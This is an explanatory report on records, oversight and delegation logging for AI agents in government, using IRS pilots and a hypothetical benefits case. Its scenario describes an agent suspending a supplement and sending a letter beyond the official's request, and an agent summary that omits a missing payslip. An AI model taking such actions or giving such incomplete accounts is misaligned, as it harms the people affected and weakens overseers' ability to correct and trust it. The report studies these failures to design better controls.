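Federal law requires agencies to preserve records of their decisions, but not everything an AI system produces counts as a record. Graham (2026) reported on new guidance that August in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an output is likely to be a federal record if an agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. Whether someone relied on it to make a decision also matters. The summary in Reyes's file would probably qualify.

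The agent's intermediate work is less protected from deletion, because the guidance allows agencies to destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the record that follows. If the agent first made notes on all four pages and then condensed them, the IRS might treat the notes as intermediary and delete them. But those notes could show whether the agent did not read the employer's letter or read it and treated it as unimportant.

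The IRS policy requires staff to keep prompt logs for one year, test logs until newer ones replace them, and documentation of each AI use for as long as the use lasts plus three years. AI systems that process taxpayer information must have audit trails, but the policy gives no separate retention period for these. If Reyes learns about the omission after 18 months, the IRS may still have a description of how the agent was supposed to work but not the prompts from her case. The people in Michigan's *Cahoo* case needed evidence several years after the agency accused them.

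### Whether the agent counts as high-impact

In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets the main federal rules for agencies' use of AI. Its stricter requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, and train the people who operate them. They must also provide human oversight, collect feedback from users and the public, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

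The agency must also complete an impact assessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on it, and the person who accepts the remaining risk signs it. The IRS policy calls this person an "accountable agency official" and requires the agency to record the official's name and the approval date in its inventory of AI uses. In Reyes's case, the employee would answer for deciding to keep her refund on hold, while the accountable official would answer for letting employees rely on summaries that might omit something.

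The models that flag returns seem likely to fall under these rules. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for detecting fraudulent use of government services, and the IRS adds AI that influences whether it audits someone. The agent is harder to classify because it works after the fraud models flag the return. OMB also says that AI can be part of a high-impact decision process without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

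The IRS could argue that the decision is based on the taxpayer's documents and that the summary only helps an employee read them. That would be reasonable if employees normally read the documents. But if an employee reads only the summary, the summary seems to be the principal basis for the decision. OMB makes clear that a system can be high-impact even with human oversight, so an employee's final approval does not settle whether this one is.

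The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, has already read the test to exclude supporting tools. In August 2026 it told other agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably did not need the extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Canada's directive, by contrast, covers many supporting tools.

Even if the agent is high-impact, the pilot may be exempt. OMB lets agencies run a pilot without the minimum safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. At the IRS, a board makes the final decision on certification. A limited trial is a sensible way to find out how often summaries omit things, but only if the IRS checks for omissions.

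### Missing test records and fewer staff

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, examined the agency's compliance with M-25-21 in September 2026. TIGTA still judged the agency's risk management against M-25-21, although a later memorandum, M-26-04, had added rules for buying language models. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026), TIGTA found testing documents for only one of the five AI uses it reviewed.

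The sample was small. IRS staff told TIGTA's inspectors that they had checked the data but had not recorded the checks. Managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but TIGTA found that they had not made it a priority. The checks may have been adequate, but TIGTA could not confirm this from the files. The IRS accepted a recommendation to standardise its procedures and said it had already done so.

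The agency also promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was using as of November 2026. OMB had given agencies 365 days, until early April, to document the required safeguards. Under the memorandum, an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless it has a waiver. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reported that the IRS was using AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

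The public can see only part of this activity. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in the IRS inventory in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. GAO also found that the inventory was incomplete. The policy requires the internal inventory to name an accountable official but does not guarantee that taxpayers can see it.

The IRS has a strong incentive to make the agent work. Its workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to NYSSCPA's *TIGTA Flags Major IRS Management and Performance Challenges for 2026*, and TIGTA (2025) reported that Treasury leaders expected AI to help make up for the cuts. The agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount remained mostly unchanged (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

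By November, TIGTA considered the number of staff consistent with historical levels. But *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the cuts had happened quickly and many experienced employees had left. An experienced employee might wonder why Reyes had sent no explanation for the wage discrepancy and open her original pages. GAO found that the IRS also had too few skilled employees to support and develop its AI tools. Those employees would have to investigate if summaries kept leaving out the same kind of document.

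Clifford said the IRS would extend the agent to other areas once it was "tested and proven to be successful", but FedScoop does not report how the agency will measure success. If the IRS measures only how quickly employees close cases, Reyes's case would count as a success.

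## Records of delegation between AI agents

The IRS is testing one agent that would summarise a taxpayer's reply for an employee. An agency could divide such work among several agents that pass tasks to one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes chains in which one agent assigns a task to a second, which assigns part of it to a third. A mistake can enter at any of these handovers, which ordinary logs often leave out.

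### Ten entries in a log

Suppose Joan Pell, a benefits officer, asks a coordinating agent to check whether Martin Osei still earns little enough to qualify for his housing supplement, and to draft a letter for her if he does not. The coordinating agent divides the work among three others. A vendor's document reader extracts the figures from Osei's payslips, a database lookup fetches his earnings from the tax office, and a letter drafter writes to him. The next day Osei receives a letter saying that the agency has suspended his supplement, although Pell asked only for a check and a draft.

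The agency's activity log has ten entries for the case:

| No. | Time | Account | Action |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Coordinating agent | Opened Osei's case file |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Document reader | Requested three payslips |
| 3 | 09:14:09 | Document reader | Returned earnings figures |
| 4 | 09:14:10 | Database lookup | Queried tax office earnings |
| 5 | 09:14:12 | Database lookup | Queried past supplement payments |
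| 6 | 09:14:13 | Database lookup | Saved the results to the case file |
| 7 | 09:14:15 | Coordinating agent | Ran the earnings test (result: over the limit) |
| 8 | 09:14:19 | Letter drafter | Drafted a letter |
| 9 | 09:14:24 | Letter drafter | Suspended the supplement |
| 10 | 09:14:26 | Letter drafter | Sent the letter |

Every entry in the log is accurate, but a reader can use it to answer almost none of the five questions that apply to any government decision. The log names software accounts, so it does not show who had legal authority to suspend the supplement. It records that Osei failed the earnings test, but not who set the limit. It does not show what Pell saw before the letter went out, or whether she could have stopped it. The log survived, but the vendor keeps the document reader's detailed records, and Osei cannot read the log or those records.

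### Two instructions that leave the same log

An investigator might hope to work out from the log who asked for the suspension. Suppose Tom Grant, an official in the compliance team, had used the same coordinating agent that morning. He had told it to recheck several hundred supplements, including Osei's, and to suspend any that no longer qualified. There are now at least two explanations for the ten entries:

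- All ten actions belonged to Pell's review, and the software went beyond her request.
- The first eight belonged to Pell's review. The last two belonged to Grant's recheck, and the software did what he had asked.

Both explanations fit the log equally well. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, proved that this problem is a general one. Their proof covers audit logs and also causal traces, which record which action triggered which. It has four steps:

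1. An investigator has a list of actions, the causal links between them, and details of each action such as its time, account and result.
2. Each action also belongs to a delegation, meaning a grant of authority from someone, but none of the recorded information identifies it.
3. Take any log with at least two actions, and suppose there were two delegations. Divide the actions between the delegations in one way, then in a different way.
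4. Nothing in the log or the trace changes. Two different histories therefore leave identical evidence, and no method that relies on that evidence alone can tell them apart.

A causal trace might show that the earnings test in entry 7 triggered the suspension in entry 9. That would not settle the matter, because Grant's instruction could have applied to a result of Pell's review.

The proof is simple and depends almost entirely on its second step. If the agency had run Pell's and Grant's tasks under separate accounts, the account names would have shown whose task each action belonged to. The result therefore means that there is no general way to identify delegations from logs, though some logs may be sufficient. The paper's six-action illustration fails because its two groupings, by trace and by tool, put the same three actions together, but the general proof does not rely on that illustration.

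Mishra and Sharad also used simulated workloads to test several ways of guessing from the log which actions belonged to the same delegation. Grouping actions by trace recovered only 6 per cent of a typical delegation's actions when agents worked on separate parts of a task in parallel, and 4 per cent when they often retried failed steps. In a third workload it recovered all of them, because traces and delegations coincided in that workload. Grouping actions that occurred close together in time usually captured the whole delegation, but in the parallel workload it typically left 169 possible ways of dividing up the actions. The researchers chose conditions that would make guessing difficult, so the results do not show how often it would fail in a real office.

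### What a delegation record holds

If nobody can reliably reconstruct a delegation afterwards, the software has to record it when one agent hands a task to another. The record for the letter drafter's part in Pell's review might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | 118-4: draft a letter to Martin Osei |
| Parent task | 118: Pell's review of Osei's supplement |
| Assigned by | Coordinating agent, acting for Joan Pell |
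| Carried out by | Letter drafter, version 3.2 |
| Authority passed on | Read Osei's case file; draft a letter |
| Limits | This case only; no sending; no change to payments; expires at 17:00 |
| Time assigned | 09:14:17 |

Every action in the log then has a task number. If entry 9 has the number 118-4, the suspension came from Pell's review and exceeded the limits of that task. If its number leads back to Grant's recheck, the investigator should speak to Grant.

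The parent task is easy to overlook, but it links each task in the chain to the one before it. A case number could not replace it, because Pell and Grant were both dealing with Osei's case and their tasks would have the same number. A session number, which identifies one continuous run of a program, would not work either. An agent that retries a failed step may start a new session, and a vendor's agent will usually have its own sessions.

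The time matters because authority can change while agents are working. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes three times to check permission: when a task begins, each time an agent opens a source, and before the result goes out. Suppose Pell moves to another department at noon and loses access to Osei's file. A task she started at 11:55 would pass the first check but might fail the other two. Tallam treats the choice between these checks as a policy decision that the organisation should make openly, since stricter checks can halt work halfway through.

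Which software writes the record also matters. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and the tools they use. The gateway confirms which official started the task, attaches the task number to each action, and treats any label supplied by an agent as unverified. If the task number is missing, the gateway marks the delegation as unknown. In a small test, the extra information added 247 bytes to each log entry and, in 95 per cent of cases, delayed the action by less than a third of a millisecond. The added storage and delay are therefore a weak argument against keeping such records, though they could increase in a large system.

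A gateway can record only what passes through it. If the vendor's document reader sent Osei's payslips to another company's scanning service from the vendor's own computers, the agency's gateway would not record the transfer. The agency would need a contract requiring the vendor to record it and give the agency the record.

The record also has to be hard to alter. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks protection on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system allows only additions. At the third, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an entry breaks the links that follow. At the highest, digital signatures let outsiders check the record without relying on the agency's system. Signing a log after Osei complains would prove only that nobody had changed it since then.

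Even a perfect delegation record would leave some of the five questions open, because it would not show who chose the earnings limit or what was on Pell's screen. The agency would also need to record the version of the rule and, separately, any sign-off.

### Authority can only shrink

The letter drafter could suspend the supplement because its account had permission to do so. The agency might, for example, have reused the account of an older program that handled both letters and payments. A common safeguard is to let an agent use only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain also has. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents while they run, defines an agent's authority as the intersection of these sets of permissions.

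In Pell's review, the three sets look like this:

| Permission | Joan Pell | Coordinating agent, for this review | Letter drafter's account | Shared by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Osei's case file | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Query tax office earnings | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Draft a letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Send a letter | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Suspend a supplement | Yes | No | Yes | No |

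The letter drafter may therefore read the file and draft a letter. Pell and the drafter's account both have permission to suspend a supplement, but the agent between them does not, so the permission cannot pass from Pell to the drafter. Entries 9 and 10 would both have been outside the drafter's authority, and software that enforced the rule would have blocked them.

Suppose Grant has the same permissions as Pell, and for Grant's recheck the agency also let the coordinating agent send letters and suspend supplements. The intersection then includes both actions, so the suspension forbidden in Pell's review is permitted in Grant's recheck. Anyone checking the suspension needs to know which task it belonged to, which the ordinary log cannot show.

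Adding another agent to the chain can remove permissions but never add them. If no permissions remain, Besanson's design stops the task. When an action has several approvers, such as a benefits officer and a manager, all of them must approve it unless the agency explicitly specifies that any one is enough.

Some limits are harder to enforce than a list of permissions. Suppose Osei must have 14 days to respond before anyone suspends his supplement. The letter drafter may not have the date when the agency first contacted him, and without it the drafter cannot apply the rule. Besanson would assign the check to whichever agent with the necessary information is closest to the action, which here might be the coordinating agent. In a simulated purchasing task, the design prevented every breach of a firm rule as long as the software encoded the rules exactly, but breaches reappeared when he introduced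 errors into the checks.

Authority can also grow by accident. Tallam describes a company's AI platform meant to confine each user to one workspace. When the software failed to connect a user to the workspace, it fell back on wider access without warning. Another part of the platform reported success even when the connection had failed. No attacker was involved, and competent engineers had made both choices in their ordinary work. The remedy for the fallback was to refuse any request whose limits the software could not establish. A benefits agency would need the same default, because an AI agent whose limits have been lost might otherwise act with all the permissions of its account.

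### How much of the chain a log recovers

Nian and colleagues offer two measures of how well a record shows who was behind each action. Both start from the true chain of responsibility, which runs from the agent or tool that acted back to the person who began the task. For the letter drafter, the chain's members are the drafter, the coordinating agent and the official. An investigator follows the record back from the action until a member is missing.

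Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the whole chain is recorded. Attribution chain depth is the average number of chain members recorded per action. The ordinary log of Osei's case records only the account that took each of the 10 relevant actions, so its completeness is 0 ÷ 10 = 0 and its depth is 10 ÷ 10 = 1.

Suppose the agency begins to record delegations, but the vendor's document reader drops the task numbers. For the suspension and the sending of the letter, the new record shows that the coordinating agent requested them but not for which official:

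| Actions | Number of actions | Members in the true chain | Members recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coordinating agent (1, 7) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Document reader (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Database lookup (4, 5, 6) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drafting the letter (8) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Suspending the supplement and sending the letter (9, 10) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Six of the ten actions now have a complete chain, so completeness is 0.6. The depth is (2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 2) ÷ 10 = 2.2. With a perfect record it would be 2.8.

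Despite the improvement, the record still doesn't show who was behind the suspension. Both measures count every action equally, so a log that traced the suspension but not two database queries would get the same scores. An agency should therefore report the figures separately for actions that affect someone's rights, and could reasonably require a completeness of 1 for those actions. Nian and colleagues leave the required score to each organisation and give no guidance on how to set it.

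Calculating the measures also requires knowing the true chain of delegation, so an investigator who has only the log cannot do it. The measures are more useful before a system goes live, when testers can assign tasks themselves and check whether the record leads back to them.

Current tools may do badly on such a test. Nian and colleagues examined their own program, which checks each action before an agent carries it out. It kept signed records and added a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds, but it recorded only the acting agent and its session, not the full chain above it. They also tested a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, for cases where the logs are missing. With all the agents' names removed, the method correctly attributed between 21 and 25 per cent of the material, compared with at most 4 per cent for the alternatives. The signal could help show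 which agent wrote a paragraph of Osei's letter, but not which official had asked for it.

### Accepting liability or stopping

Pell could not reasonably check the work of an agent several handovers away. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human at the top for renewed authority. The rules would be stricter for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email.

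Under their scheme, each party in the chain answers to the one above it. If the vendor's document reader passed the payslips to another company's software, which misread them, the agency would hold the vendor responsible, and the vendor would seek compensation from the other company. Each agent would also check the work it had delegated and sign a report about it. The agency would not have to investigate companies it had never dealt with, but it would depend on how well the vendor had checked their work.

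The first option suits commerce better than government. In practice a company would have to accept liability on its agent's behalf. A vendor could promise to pay for the consequences of misread payslips, but that promise would not give it the power to suspend a benefit. If Osei had lost his home, money paid months later might not repair the harm. An agent should stop when the next step uses a public power that nobody has delegated to it.

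In Osei's case, the right place to stop was between entries 8 and 9. Pell would have received the draft letter, the earnings figures and a request to approve the suspension. If Pell did not reply in time, the software in Besanson's design would treat her silence as a refusal.

Stopping more often for approval would not necessarily make the process safer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought. If Pell had to approve all ten actions in every case, she would probably click through them, and her name would be on a suspension she had barely considered. Tomašev and colleagues want systems to let routine steps pass and require more attention when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Their paper does not test this framework, so it cannot show how many stops an official can handle well.

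### The agent's account of its own work

Pell could ask the coordinating agent why Osei's supplement had stopped. The agent would probably give a clear answer, but that answer would be another output of the system under investigation. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the system that took an action may also generate the explanation and checks used to justify it.

Shi and DiFranzo note that such accounts can also hide the point at which the decisive action occurred when an agent condenses many steps into a short summary. A longer account would not necessarily solve this, because Tomašev and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happened inside it.

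An omission could easily matter in a benefit review. Suppose one of Osei's three payslips would not open, and the other two included overtime. The coordinating agent might report that his average pay was over the limit without mentioning the third payslip. Pell could read the whole report and find nothing wrong with it. Entry 2 shows only that the document reader requested three payslips, so she would need a record from the file store showing that it had delivered two.

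An agency can use an agent's explanation to decide where to look, but it should establish what happened from the gateway and tool logs, which record actions independently of what the agent later writes.

### Technical permission and legal authority

A computer system allows an action if the account has the right settings. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and point out that an agent can hold valid credentials but lack the authority for a particular request. They want every significant action to be traceable to a human, within the limits of what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards.

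A government decision has to be traced past Pell herself to the source of her legal power, which must be a statute and usually a written delegation. A system administrator can give her account permission to suspend supplements, but this does not give her the legal power to do so. If the administrator makes a mistake, the intersection rule will not catch it, because the calculation starts from Pell's permissions. The error can then pass down to every agent below her.

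Pell and Grant might also hold the power lawfully but have no right to pass it on to another official or to a computer. Then even Grant's instruction would be legally doubtful, although the software allowed every step. The record for the parent task should therefore cite the statute and the instrument that give the official the power, along with any provision that lets a program use it. Besanson acknowledges that his design does not certify legal compliance, since a system can correctly enforce rules that misstate the law.

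Surapani and colleagues place "human users or data subjects" at the top of the chain, as the source of legitimate authority. This works for someone who asks an agent to book a holiday. In a benefit review, Pell is the user and Osei is the data subject. Osei delegated nothing, but he bears the consequences and has the strongest reason to challenge them. A record designed only around the person who gave the instruction could leave him out.

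### What developers publish and governments require

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents to see which controls they described clearly. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, including technical documentation and governance frameworks. Forty documents clearly described how the system managed agents' access to tools, and 37 clearly described traces of what agents had done. Only six clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop an action before it took effect. Four described independent checking of the results, two described how to repair a mistake, and one described how someone could contest an action.

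These numbers do not show how common such controls are in practice, because companies may have controls they do not publish, and there is little reason for a research paper about coding agents to describe an appeals process. But Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with a lot of detail about how the systems ran, and even these contained little information about stopping and correcting agents. A public body that relied on such documents when choosing a system would learn much more about what the agents could do than about how to reverse their actions.

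A complete trace would not be much use to Osei, and it might contain other people's data. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may need only four things: the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected. The suspension letter could provide all four, along with the task number, which an official handling his complaint could use to find the full record.

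The technical standards for such records are still under development. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, has no built-in support for long chains of delegation or for giving an agent access to only some of a tool's functions. Tallam describes proposals for new standards, including an extension of the login standard OpenID Connect that would verify each step in a chain of delegation.

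None of the public bodies in the earlier cases is known to keep records of delegation between AI agents. Surapani and colleagues found few documented systems of any kind that reliably kept actions traceable, limited and open to challenge from start to finish. The logs that the EU AI Act requires need not name the person who approved a benefit decision. Canada's 2025 questionnaire comes closest because it asks whether a system's log identifies the authorised decision-maker.
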